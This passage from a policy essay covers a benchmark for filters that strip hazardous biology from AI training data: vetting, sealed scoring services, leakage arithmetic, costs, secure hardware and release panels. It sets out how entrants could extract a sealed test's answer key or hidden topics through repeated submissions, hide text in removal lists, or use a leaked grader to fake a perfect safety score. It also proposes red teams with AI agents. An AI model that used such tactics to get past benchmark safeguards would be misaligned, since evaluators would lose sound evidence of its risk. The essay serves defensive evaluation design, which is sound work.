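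Vetting also delays research. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* says that reviews for work with restricted biological terms or sequences may take up to 30 days. Bloomfield and colleagues, who say that NIH committees can take months, want guaranteed deadlines and would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Lifting them is a hard choice for laboratory data, because nobody can restore the restrictions once the data have spread.

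That choice mostly doesn't arise with a filtering benchmark, because doctors in an outbreak need the virus's genome and the latest papers, not a labelled corpus for training filters. Delay is more likely to make a contest unfair, since an entrant who waits 30 days for labels in a 90-day contest loses a third of the time. The organiser can prevent this by vetting entrants before the contest opens.

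Gatekeepers also make inconsistent decisions. Scientists have complained that some NIH access decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at blocking disfavoured research, and NSABB's members split 12 to 6 over one paper after hearing the same evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a right of appeal to a neutral body. This right matters even more if an AI company runs the benchmark, because the company would be deciding whether its competitors get the data. The organiser can measure the inconsistency by giving two reviewers the same 30 applications and counting how often they disagree. If they disagree on ten, the written criteria need revising.

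Few people can check results that depend on restricted material, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) warns that limits on who may do sensitive research and see the results could reduce the number and quality of studies. Academics also have little reason to take part. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic who sits on promotion committees, says that universities reward open code and open models, and that most committees would not see a restricted release as a meaningful contribution.

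An organiser can pay a few independent teams to try to reproduce the main results and publish whatever they find. If each of five teams has a 1% chance a year of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak in any year is about 5%. Five teams will miss errors that 500 readers might have found, so the organiser should ask them to look for specific problems, such as mislabelled vaccine research, as well as rerun the code.

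## Scoring submissions without handing out the material

Most entrants only need to know how well their filter worked, and the organiser can find that out without showing them the sensitive material. In evaluation as a service, participants send in their method and the organiser runs and scores it, so the test material never leaves the organiser's computers. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this with the usual practice in computer science of sending the test data to every participant and collecting their answers. It argues for moving the programs to the data when the data are too large or too private to send out.

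### A round of the contest, step by step

1. The organiser publishes the pool, the training code and a practice test on a harmless subject, so that participants can rehearse on their own computers.
2. A participant submits either the code of a filter or a list of the documents to keep.
3. If the participant sent code, the organiser runs it over the pool on a machine with no internet connection and no copy of the hazard test. The organiser takes only the list of documents to keep from that machine.
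4. The organiser trains the fixed model on those documents.
5. The organiser gives the model public tests of general ability and a sealed test of hazardous knowledge.
6. The participant receives a few rounded scores.

A filtering contest has an advantage over most services of this kind because the participant's program reads only public web pages. The organiser puts the sealed questions to a model that it trained with its own code. In a contest for search engines, the participant's program has to read the secret data to search it.

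A list of selected documents is easier and safer for the organiser to handle than code. Yes-or-no decisions for a pool of 410 million documents fit in a file of about 51 megabytes, and the organiser never has to run participants' code. But a list doesn't show how the participant chose the documents, and nobody can apply it to next year's web pages. A sensible compromise would be to accept lists in the early rounds and require code from the finalists.

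### Precedents

The TIRA service has hosted contests like this since 2012, at first mainly in text forensics, which includes working out who wrote a document. Early on, each team installed its program on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that TIRA hosted. To score the program, TIRA copied the machine into a closed environment, cut off the internet and ran the program on the hidden data. It then saved the results and deleted the copy, in case the program had stored any of the data.

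According to *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues, 2023), this took organisers so much manual work that it did not spread far beyond two series of contests. In the current version of TIRA, a team uploads its program with everything needed to run it, and TIRA runs it automatically without internet access. For two contests in 2023, 71 of the 170 registered teams submitted programs, which produced 647 sets of results. Some teams are evidently willing to make the extra effort of submitting software, although the figures don't show how many of the other 99 it deterred.

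A 2015 contest at TREC, a long-running series of tests for search technology, set a task closer to filtering. Programs had to find nearly every relevant document in a collection while examining as few irrelevant ones as possible. Participants could practise over the internet, but for the sensitive collections they had to submit a program that ran without human help. Hanbury and colleagues report that the only feedback participants received was a summary of how many relevant documents their program had found by each stage of its search.

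OpenSAFELY uses a similar arrangement for the health records of over 99% of people in England. The Bennett Institute (2025) at Oxford explains that researchers write their code on their own computers using randomly generated dummy records. They put the code on GitHub, and OpenSAFELY runs it on the real records inside a secure data centre. Researchers can view tables and graphs there but can't take them out until at least two trained people have checked them. A public log shows who ran what and when.

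The checkers mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. Most checks take under 30 minutes, and most requests are complete within seven days, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). A filtering contest could avoid most of this work, because every participant gets the same few numbers and a program can check their format.

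The closest precedent for the sealed test is AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. Its organiser, the industry association MLCommons, commissioned 24,000 prompts and randomly split them into practice and official sets of 12,000 each. A tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request, while the official set stays confidential (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to check whether developers have tuned their systems to the old ones.

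MLCommons also keeps its grading software secret. The software uses a group of language models to judge whether each response breaks the rules, and a developer with a copy could use it to screen a chatbot's answers and get a perfect grade without making the chatbot perfectly safe. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that lets developers use the real grader on about half of the full prompt set, but they are not allowed to publish those results under the MLCommons name.

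MLCommons has to send AILuminate's prompts to the chatbot it is testing, so a company that runs the chatbot on its own servers could record them. A filtering contest would avoid this weakness because the organiser trains and runs the models itself and never sends the sealed questions to anyone else's computer.

### How much a score gives away

Scores also carry information about the sealed test. O'Brien and colleagues' corrected set has 868 four-choice biology questions, so its answer key holds 1,736 bits, at 2 bits per answer. A score given as a whole percentage from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits. Recovering the key from such scores would therefore take at least 261 submissions (1,736 ÷ 6.66, rounded up).

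The organiser can raise that number by rounding more coarsely, at the cost of some precision. If a model would answer 34% of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on 868 of them is √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 868), or 1.6 points. Rounding adds a little more error. (For a rounding step of w points, the added error is about w ÷ √12, and the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.)

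| Rounding | Possible scores | Most bits per score | Fewest submissions to recover the key | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 869 | 9.8 | 178 | 1.60 points |
| Nearest point | 101 | 6.7 | 261 | 1.63 points |
| Nearest 2 points | 51 | 5.7 | 307 | 1.70 points |
| Nearest 5 points | 21 | 4.4 | 396 | 2.15 points |

Scores can be rounded to the nearest 2 points with almost no loss of precision. Publishing a score of 34.22% reveals more about the test but adds no information about the filter.

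The minimum of 261 attempts assumes that someone can choose every answer. A participant in a filtering contest chooses only documents, so recovering the answer key would take far more attempts. The key is also just a string of letters, which is useless without the questions. A malicious participant is more likely to want to know which documents the sealed test depends on, since that reveals what the experts consider dangerous.

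Repeatedly halving the pool takes fewer submissions. Suppose someone divides the pool into 1,024 topics, one of which holds the answers to 50 of the 868 questions. They submit a filter that removes half the topics and check whether the hazard score drops, which shows which half contains that topic. They then divide that half in the same way. Ten rounds would identify the topic, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

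In practice the signal would be weak. If losing the topic cut the model's accuracy on those 50 questions from 60% to 25%, the overall score would fall by about 2 points. Two similar models that disagree on a fifth of the questions could easily differ by 1.5 points by chance. The participant would have to repeat each round several times, so the search might take 50 to 100 submissions. A limit of three or five submissions per team would prevent this search, as long as participants can't register under multiple names.

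OpenSAFELY also has to guard against people comparing two results. In an example from its *Applying statistical disclosure control*, one table shows 8 people with heart disease in an age group, and another shows that 7 people in the same group are men. Neither table identifies anyone, but subtracting one count from the other reveals a single woman. OpenSAFELY therefore makes researchers remove any count of 7 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5. A contest organiser could similarly refuse to score two submissions from one team that differ by only a few documents.

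Public leaderboards make comparison easier because every team can learn from every other team's submissions. Fröbe and colleagues cite advice to keep results and descriptions of methods private while a contest is open, and warn that teams otherwise tend to combine the leading entries instead of developing new ideas. Another reason for privacy in a filtering contest is that combining the removal lists of several good filters concentrates the hazardous documents.

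The organiser can also split the sealed test in half, using one half for the scores that teams see during the contest and the other for the final ranking. A filter tuned to the first half would do noticeably worse on the second. Scores on each half would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the organiser needs to start with a long test.

### Per-question results, logs and model weights

Per-question results leak far more than total scores. In an ordinary four-option quiz, someone who learned which answers were right could recover the whole key in three attempts by answering A to every question, then B, then C. In a filtering contest, per-question results would show how removing a set of documents affected every question at once. Participants would want these results to find out what a filter missed, but the organiser should release only broad subject scores.

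Several broad scores together can reveal much more than one. AILuminate's grades have five levels, so one grade carries at most 2.3 bits, but a report with a grade for each of its 12 hazards could carry 28 bits. Topic scores are also less precise than the total. If the 868 questions were divided equally among six topics, each topic score would have a standard error of about 4 points. Three scores, for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, would probably be enough.

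If the organiser lets participants' programs train on a restricted forget corpus inside the service, logs and error messages can leak the corpus, because a program can print a document or crash with its text in the error message. Logs and error messages are harmless when a filter reads only the public pool. OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* forbids commands that print patient records, limits users to the last 10 kilobytes of each log and almost never allows a log to leave the secure environment.

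A ten-kilobyte limit is reasonable for health records, where it allows only a few rows about arbitrary patients, but it is too loose for prose, where it allows about 1,700 words, which could include the most important page of a paper. The organiser should instead return a short code from a fixed list, such as "out of memory" or "wrong output format". Participants can debug on a harmless corpus in the same format, as OpenSAFELY's users do with dummy records.

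A program that has read the restricted corpus could also hide text in its list of documents, by keeping a document for each one and removing a document for each zero. The papers in WMDP's biology corpus average about 25 kilobytes of text, so a 51-megabyte list could hold roughly 2,000 of them. The organiser can prevent this leak by training on the list without returning it. At least as much text could be hidden in a trained classifier, so the organiser should keep that too. Participants whose filters use only public data can have everything back.

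The trained model's weights are mostly safe to return. Training ends before the model is tested on the sealed questions, so the weights contain nothing from them, and a well-filtered model contains less knowledge about weapons than models anyone can already download. But the organiser should delete any copy it has retrained on hazardous text to measure how quickly the model relearns.

The exception is a submission designed to select hazardous material. A filter could keep virology papers and discard nearly everything else, and the organiser would then pay to train a model that specialises in virology. To prevent this, the rules can require every filter to keep at least, say, 80% of the pool. The organiser can also withhold the weights of any model that scores higher on the hazard test than the model trained on the unfiltered pool.

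### What the service costs

Training a language model takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, which by this rule took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁰, about 190 times fewer.

The larger model took about 15,600 chip-hours, so the smaller one would take about 82 if it used the chips as efficiently. Small models often use them less efficiently, so an organiser should measure the actual chip-hours before announcing a budget.

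Running the filters could cost more than training the small models. O'Brien and colleagues' filter took 2,880 chip-hours for the whole pool. A run on 20 billion tokens needs only about 4% of the pool, but filtering that much would still take about 115 chip-hours. The table shows the costs of a contest with 20 teams, three small submissions per team and five finalists. The rate is $7.30 per chip-hour, the most O'Brien's team could have paid on average.

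| Job | Runs | Chip-hours each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 4% of the pool | 60 | 115 | $50,000 |
| Train a small model, including one on unfiltered text | 61 | 82 | $37,000 |
| Filter the whole pool | 5 | 2,880 | $105,000 |
| Train a full-size model, including one on unfiltered text | 6 | 15,600 | $683,000 |

The total is about $875,000, or $720,000 if participants run their own filters and submit lists. More than three quarters of it pays for six large models. An organiser who can't afford them could run the whole contest with small models for under $90,000, but this would work only if small models are enough to tell which filter is better.

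The computing bill doesn't include staff time. *SimLab* (2025), which describes a platform for testing conversational search systems, lists cost, maintenance and day-to-day operation among the main difficulties of evaluation as a service. Automation greatly reduces the work. Without it, the principal organiser of MIREX, a contest for software that analyses music, ran every team's program by hand, because copyright prevented the organisers from distributing the recordings.

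### When small models can only guess

A billion-parameter model may score close to 25% on four-choice questions no matter what the filter removed from its training data, and lack of knowledge is only part of the reason. The model also needs the skill to read four options, compare them and reply with the right letter. Scoring also discards partial knowledge. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and a wrong one 2%, it gets the question wrong. If filtering halves the correct answer's probability to 0.5%, the model has lost some knowledge, but its score doesn't change.

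More questions would help, but they would be expensive. For a 1-point gap between two models to be twice its standard error, the test would need about 8,000 questions if one model was right and the other wrong on a fifth of them. At the $54 per question that WMDP cost, 8,000 questions would come to over $430,000.

The organiser could keep a sealed set of hazardous documents and measure each model's average prediction loss on them. This measure has no threshold between right and wrong answers, because the loss on a token rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, whenever the probability of the correct token halves. Scoring for O'Brien and colleagues' cloze questions also starts from probabilities, but it then reduces the result to right or wrong.

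Loss also rises if a filter removes all scientific writing, so the organiser needs a comparison set of harmless papers in the same style:

excess loss = (rise in loss on hazardous documents) − (rise in loss on harmless ones),

where both rises are relative to the unfiltered model. The *Gradient Routing* results on virology, for example, give an excess loss of 0.182 − 0.032 = 0.15, with ordinary web pages as the comparison. If this figure varied between documents with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 200 documents would give a standard error of only 0.014. Web pages are a weak comparison, though, because they don't share the papers' style. Harmless virology papers would be better.

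A model can have a fairly low average loss on a hazardous paper without having learned the few facts that matter, because most of the paper's words are ordinary. Experts could mark the words that carry those facts, and the organiser could measure loss only on those words. The documents should also come from outside the pool, since a model may predict a passage well just because it has memorised it.

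Filtering experiments by Shilov and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford found clear differences in small models' loss on biology and medicine. No published study seems to have checked whether small models' loss on sealed hazardous documents predicts which filter removes the most knowledge from large models. The organiser can test this with its own five finalists. If the filters rank in a very different order at full size, the organiser should use small models only to eliminate obviously bad entries.

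### Believing a score that nobody can check

Participants have to trust the organiser's hazard score. They may suspect a mistake, or favouritism if the organiser has entered its own filter. The organiser can address some of these worries by publishing more about its method. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, publishes its testing policy so that outsiders can hold it to account. MLCommons' *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) proposes documented, auditable procedures for replacing AILuminate's prompts, with quality measures that don't rely on editorial judgement alone.

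Safety can become an excuse for withholding harmless details. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticises companies for revealing so little about their private tests that readers can do little more than trust them. In one trial, for example, Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, but the published description did not explain whether scores could exceed 100%. Anthropic could have stated the range of possible scores without helping an attacker. The organiser of a filtering contest should publish the number of questions, the scoring formula and the score expected from guessing.

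The organiser can also prove that it hasn't changed the test. Before the contest opens, it combines the sealed questions with a long random number and publishes a hash of the result. An auditor who later sees the questions and the number can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

The auditor can then rescore some of the saved models, which takes far less computation than retraining them. If six of 60 scores were wrong, checking 20 at random would find at least one of them about 92% of the time, compared with 68% for checking ten. The auditor would have to read the sealed questions, so the organiser should vet them as strictly as anyone else with access to such material.

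Epoch AI suggests that tests by outside bodies may deserve more trust, because companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities. But outside bodies need funding, which can cause trouble, as Epoch found with FrontierMath, its set of mostly private mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a set Epoch held back for checking. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from revealing the partnership earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the partnership,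 and Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have been more open.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but people who had trusted the score now had a reason to doubt it. Epoch could have prevented much of the dispute by disclosing the arrangement before OpenAI announced a result. An AI company might well pay for a filtering contest's computing, and might also enter a filter. The organiser should therefore publish who funds the contest, who has seen the sealed test and on what written terms, and refuse any contract that forbids these disclosures.

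The organiser also has reason to distrust the participants, because it is running strangers' code. A submitted filter might contain malware or try to read another team's entry. TIRA gives each team a separate private store for its software and gives programs read-only access to the data. A contest could also use a fresh machine for every run and set a time limit so that a badly written filter can't use up the computing budget.

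### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a closed-off part of the computer that encrypts its own memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The processor can also prove what software it loaded by producing an attestation, a signed statement containing hashes that identify the software.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses this to test a model when its developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer encrypts the model, the auditor encrypts the test, and each sends its part to the secure environment after checking the attestation. The test runs inside without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the auditor, and produces a single overall result. The environment then publishes a signed record linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test questions and the testing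 code.

Their prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors because the secure environment they chose could not use AI chips. They put the cost at 2.2 times that of the same processors without protection and 21.7 times that of an AI chip. The second figure seems too low. Their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the secure environment and $0.12 on an AI chip, a ratio of 48. The cost of the unprotected processors is roughly 21.7 times that of an AI chip.

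Even a ratio of 48 hardly matters for a short test, because 868 questions of 100 tokens each would cost about $5 and take 13 hours at those rates. The loss of accuracy is a bigger concern. The team had to store the model's weights less precisely to fit it into memory, and the model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on an AI chip. That gap is larger than many differences between filters. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure AI chips to avoid the problem for models that fit on a single chip.

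The tests used finished models, so their record would not show which documents a model had trained on. A filtering contest would need a chain of such records linking the submitted list to the training run and the training run to the score. This may be feasible for small submissions, since a billion-parameter model fits on one chip, but someone would have to build it. Participants would also have to trust the company that makes the hardware. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make a false score harder to produce, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the sealed questions.

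Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that it was testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment. Its partners are MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the privacy-software group OpenMined, and the AI-auditing non-profit AVERI. Such arrangements are most useful when one party owns the model and another owns the questions. The organiser of a filtering contest has both, so a hash of the questions and a good auditor would give participants most of the same assurance with much less work. Secure hardware would become worthwhile if a company wanted to test its own filtered model on the sealed questions without handing over the weights.

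## Reviewing the whole package before release

Once the organiser has approved each benchmark item separately, the last step is to work out what someone could do with the whole set. A malicious actor will have all the published items at once, along with everything already on the web.

### How safe items combine

Suppose the organiser publishes two models, one trained on the unfiltered pool and one on a filtered version. Although neither is a hazard classifier, someone who has both can compare how well they predict any document. If the unfiltered model does much better, the document is probably about something the filter removed. The holdout-loss filter that Chen and colleagues tried works in a similar way.

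Scoring a million documents of average length with two 6.9-billion-parameter models would take about 23 chip-hours and cost under $200 at the earlier rate. The result would probably be cruder than a trained classifier, and the organiser would have to test by how much.

Test questions and a forget corpus can also reveal more together than either does alone. The biology forget corpus that Li and colleagues built, for instance, includes the papers behind their questions. Even if an organiser kept the record linking questions to papers private, someone with both items could rebuild much of it by searching the corpus for each question's wording. If 1,000 questions led to 1,000 different papers, that person would have narrowed 24,453 papers to 1,000 and would know which fact in each the experts had chosen to test.

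To find such combinations, the organiser can:

1. List every item it plans to release, including easily forgotten ones such as conference slides, documentation examples and error messages.
2. Take each pair of items and write down what someone could do with both that they could not do with either one.
3. Repeat this for each item and the relevant material that is already public.
4. Repeat it for each item and whatever participants are likely to publish.

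With n items there are n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 14 items make 91 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, the second step would take about 15 hours.

Checking pairs can miss a danger that arises only when three items are combined, such as a filter's code, blocklist and classifier. Fourteen items make 364 groups of three, which is too many to discuss properly. It is quicker for the organiser to list the few things it most wants to protect, such as the removal lists and the sealed topics, and ask which sets of items would be enough to reconstruct each one.

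Including already public material in the review can change the decision in either direction. O'Brien and colleagues have already published filtered and unfiltered models, so a second pair like theirs would give a malicious actor little new. But if another team published a blocklist built from the same WMDP papers, people could run it with the public filtering code and roughly reproduce removals that O'Brien and colleagues had tried to protect.

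The paper's risk statement considers each item separately. It notes that the project used existing proxy datasets, introduced no new attacks, and released models weaker than existing open-weight ones. These are good reasons, but none of them covers what someone could do by comparing the models.

### What participants may publish

Participants don't need any restricted material to cause a problem. The pool is public and their filters are their own, so they can post a removal list the day after the contest ends. The organiser can prevent this only through the rules that participants accept when they enter. Those rules could sort publications into three groups:

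- Participants may freely publish descriptions of their methods, their official scores, and anything they made for a harmless practice subject.
- They must show the organiser any blocklists, classifier weights, examples of removed documents and breakdowns by topic before publishing them.
- They may not publish removal lists or filtered datasets from the hazardous track.

One removal list is nearly harmless, but several lists combined can be dangerous. If the organiser allowed lists until the combination became dangerous, the first two teams to finish could publish theirs and the third could not. It is fairer to ban all the lists and publish the percentage of removals that each pair of filters shares.

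The organiser should promise to answer within, say, 14 days, and let participants go ahead if it misses the deadline. Otherwise a busy organiser could hold up a student's paper for months without deciding that it was dangerous.

Some participants' funders will expect them to share data. The National Academies describe a 2003 US National Institutes of Health policy that required researchers seeking over $500,000 to submit a data-sharing plan, but let them request exemptions for biosafety or national security. They also note that data can satisfy the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) even if access to it is controlled. A participant may therefore be able to satisfy both the funder and the contest, but should check before entering.

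Rules against publishing lists won't bind everyone, because disqualification is a weak threat once the prizes have been awarded, and someone who never entered can run their own filter over the pool. The organiser should therefore check whether the package would still be safe if a few lists became public. A package that is safe with two public lists might not be safe with three. In the earlier example, the third list raised the hazardous share of the overlap from 9% to 50%.

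### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups each have a similar forget corpus, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

When several groups can each release the same information, the most optimistic group determines whether it gets released, even if nine others correctly judge that it shouldn't be. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased.

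Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each group's estimate of a release's value is the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each group has a 16% chance of thinking the release is beneficial. With four such groups, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%. If the release is more harmful, with a true value of −2, each group errs only 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten groups publishes is still 21%.

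Real groups read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the 65% figure. If half of each group's 10% came from a mistake that all ten would make, the figure would fall to about 45%.

The curse also limits what one careful group can achieve. If it withholds its corpus, the chance that the other nine all do the same is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. So most of the benefit of caution comes from getting the groups to agree on a rule, ideally before any of them has a corpus to publish.

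### Why a veto is not the answer

Letting any reviewer block a release would keep the most optimistic reviewer from deciding the outcome. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the most pessimistic reviewer would then decide it. If ten reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release harmful, they will block about 65% of good releases.

The rules between these extremes do much better. The table assumes five reviewers who each have a 10% chance of making a mistake, independently of the others, whether the release is good or harmful.

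| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful release | Chance of blocking a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Publish if anyone approves | 41% | 0.001% |
| Publish if a majority approves | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Publish unless at least two object | 0.05% | 8% |
| Publish unless anyone objects | 0.001% | 41% |

If good and harmful proposals are equally common, requiring two objections to block a release is better than a majority vote when publishing a harmful release is more than nine times as bad as blocking a good one. Letting a single objection block a release is better still only when publishing a harmful one is more than 729 times as bad. Someone worried about pandemics might accept that ratio for a set of hazardous questions, but it would be hard to defend for a list of common virology terms. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the small percentages in the table would be larger.

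The table is also based on the assumption that every reviewer is equally well informed. If one virologist sees a danger that four machine-learning researchers don't understand, they shouldn't simply outvote her. The organiser could let any reviewer pause a release for two weeks by giving a written reason, then have another specialist examine that reason before the panel votes. An outright veto makes sense for something small and replaceable, such as an individual question, and the WMDP team used vetoes that way.

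Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies for groups that can't simply appoint a panel. One is to share data and reasoning, though they note that when the information is hazardous, sharing it may be what the groups disagree about. Groups can also raise their own thresholds for publishing. In one version of the model, each of four groups should publish only if it estimates the value of publishing at 1 or more, rather than at anything above zero.

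Another remedy is to defer to a majority vote or an existing institution. After two studies in the early 2000s raised fears about bioweapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until scientists could agree on guidelines at a conference the following February. Groups that can't communicate can each consider how the others would vote.

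Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection to their own proposal that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that mavericks' successes may be more memorable than their failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

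The historical objection is a good argument against giving one cautious institution control over everything. It is less persuasive for a forget corpus, because a dissenter can usually expose the organiser's mistakes without publishing the corpus. For example, a researcher who thinks the organiser mislabelled vaccine research as weapons research can publish the error rate and a few harmless examples.

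### Who should decide

The people who built the benchmark should not decide alone whether to release it, since they gain more from a popular release than from a cautious one. A reasonable panel might have two biologists, an engineer who has built filters, a security specialist, and someone from public health, none of whom helped build the benchmark. Bostrom and colleagues discuss whether people who could not publish the material themselves but would bear the consequences should have a vote. Including someone from public health partly addresses that concern.

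The panel should meet before anyone labels a document. Lewis and colleagues recommend assessing hazards before the scientific work starts. For a filtering benchmark, this matters because the panel can still decide that a record should never be created, which protects the information better than any access rule. Esvelt complains that scientific incentives discourage researchers from seeking early advice, so a funder could make the first meeting a condition of the grant.

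### Trying to misuse the package

The panel's opinion is still a guess, so the organiser should have outsiders test it. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the American standards agency, describes how developers can use red teams, people who act as attackers. It recommends choosing people for their expertise and independence, giving them a clear task and a measure of success, and compensating for any resources they lack that a real attacker would have. The advice is about getting past a model's safeguards, but most of it applies here too.

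For a filtering benchmark, the task could be to find as many hazardous documents as possible in 40 hours. Two teams would each search one half of the pool with the package and the other half using only public tools. They would use the package on opposite halves, so that neither a stronger team nor a half with more hazardous documents decided the result. If the teams find an average of 75 hazardous documents without the package and 90 with it, the release adds little, but if they find 300 with it, the organiser should remove items from the package one at a time until it learns which combination is responsible.

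The teams should have the best AI agents available, because an attacker may have them too. They should also receive a few simulated participant papers and removal lists. Their report needs careful handling, since it will describe the most effective ways to misuse the benchmark.

A single test can't rule out a cleverer attack. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates and the risk it anticipates in the real world, partly because attackers may keep learning how to misuse a model after its release. The margin should be larger when the risk is more severe or less certain.

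### Releasing in stages

NIST also suggests releasing a model to a limited audience first and gradually widening access. A benchmark organiser could begin with the harmless practice subject, then admit five vetted teams to the hazardous track, then open the contest, and publish the trained models only after it ends.

A release stage is useful only if the organiser could learn something from it that would change the next stage. Three months without reports of misuse is almost no evidence about whether misuse occurred, because an attacker who found the material helpful would not report it. But three months is long enough to discover a mislabelled topic, a log that leaks text, or an unexpected overlap between removal lists. The organiser should write down beforehand which findings would stop the next stage.

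Some items should carry a marker string, often called a canary string, which is a long random code that appears in every file of a test. Developers can exclude any document containing it from their training data. A code of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an ordinary web page will almost never contain it by accident. Developers can also check whether a finished model can complete the code, which would suggest that the model trained on the files.

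Marker strings fail if a developer doesn't search for them, or if someone copies a question into a blog post without the string. They also create a small attention hazard, because anyone who knows the string can search the web for leaked copies. The organiser should therefore give the restricted files a different string from the public ones and share it privately with developers. The organiser should also remove the strings from labelled documents before anyone trains a filter, or the filter may learn to recognise the string instead of the biology.

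### Errors and what nobody can withdraw

Someone will find a mistake after the release. NIST recommends assigning responsibility for responding to misuse in advance, practising the response, and protecting people who report problems. For a benchmark, this means a monitored address for reports, a named person who can take files down even at the weekend, and numbered versions so that participants know which scores are comparable. The organiser should announce ordinary scoring errors openly. If an error concerns sensitive content, the organiser can announce that some results have changed and give the reason only to the panel.

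The response also depends on where the item is. The organiser can close a scoring service, cancel an account, replace a sealed question or delete a record from its own server, but it can't retrieve a downloaded file or make people forget which topics worried the experts. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once its weights are public. The same is true of a published dataset.

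Taking a file down can still be worthwhile. If 30 people a day download it, removing it after a week leaves about 210 copies, compared with nearly 11,000 after a year. But a sudden removal attracts attention, so for a minor problem it may be better to wait for the next scheduled update.

### What official guidance asks for

None of the official guidance described here gives organisers a binding rule for sensitive test material. NIST's draft is voluntary and mainly addresses companies that develop models. It recommends that they publish their evaluation methods and results with as much detail "as can be disclosed without introducing risks to public safety". It also suggests documenting a representative subset of each test dataset, but allows an organisation to share sensitive details only with the appropriate national security authorities. Whoever holds the data still has to make the difficult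 decision about what counts as a risk to public safety.

NAAIMES is a network of government AI institutes in ten places, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan. Its *Best Practice* (2026) says that keeping questions or answers private reduces contamination, which inflates scores when a model has trained on the test. This supports keeping a test private for accuracy, but the document doesn't cover how evaluators should build their own tests, so it doesn't say which questions are too dangerous to publish.

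NAAIMES also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. An organiser with a sealed test could try to meet that standard by letting an independent team repeat the evaluation on its premises.

In early 2026, NIST sought comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST has also launched a programme that tests AI models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so there is an official precedent for a sealed test.

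Organisers who want to present their benchmark at a conference should read the conference's current data rules before promising to withhold anything. Reviewers may ask to see the dataset, so organisers need to decide beforehand whether reviewers count as vetted users.

### A release plan for an imaginary benchmark

Suppose a university group is planning a contest for filters that remove hazardous biology. It has a public pool, money for five full-size finalists, and a harmless practice subject, winemaking. After its review, the plan might look like this:

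| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Document pool | Published | It is already public. |
| Training code and fixed recipe | Published | Participants need them, and they say nothing about weapons. |
| Winemaking labels, questions and removal lists | Published | Outsiders can study every mistake without learning anything hazardous. |
| Short labelling guide | Published | It defines the subject without explaining why particular techniques are dangerous. |
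| Broad blocklist | Published | An expert has read it, and it sorts the pool only roughly. |
| Proxy questions | Published | They come from papers outside the forget corpus, so the two don't identify each other's important parts. |
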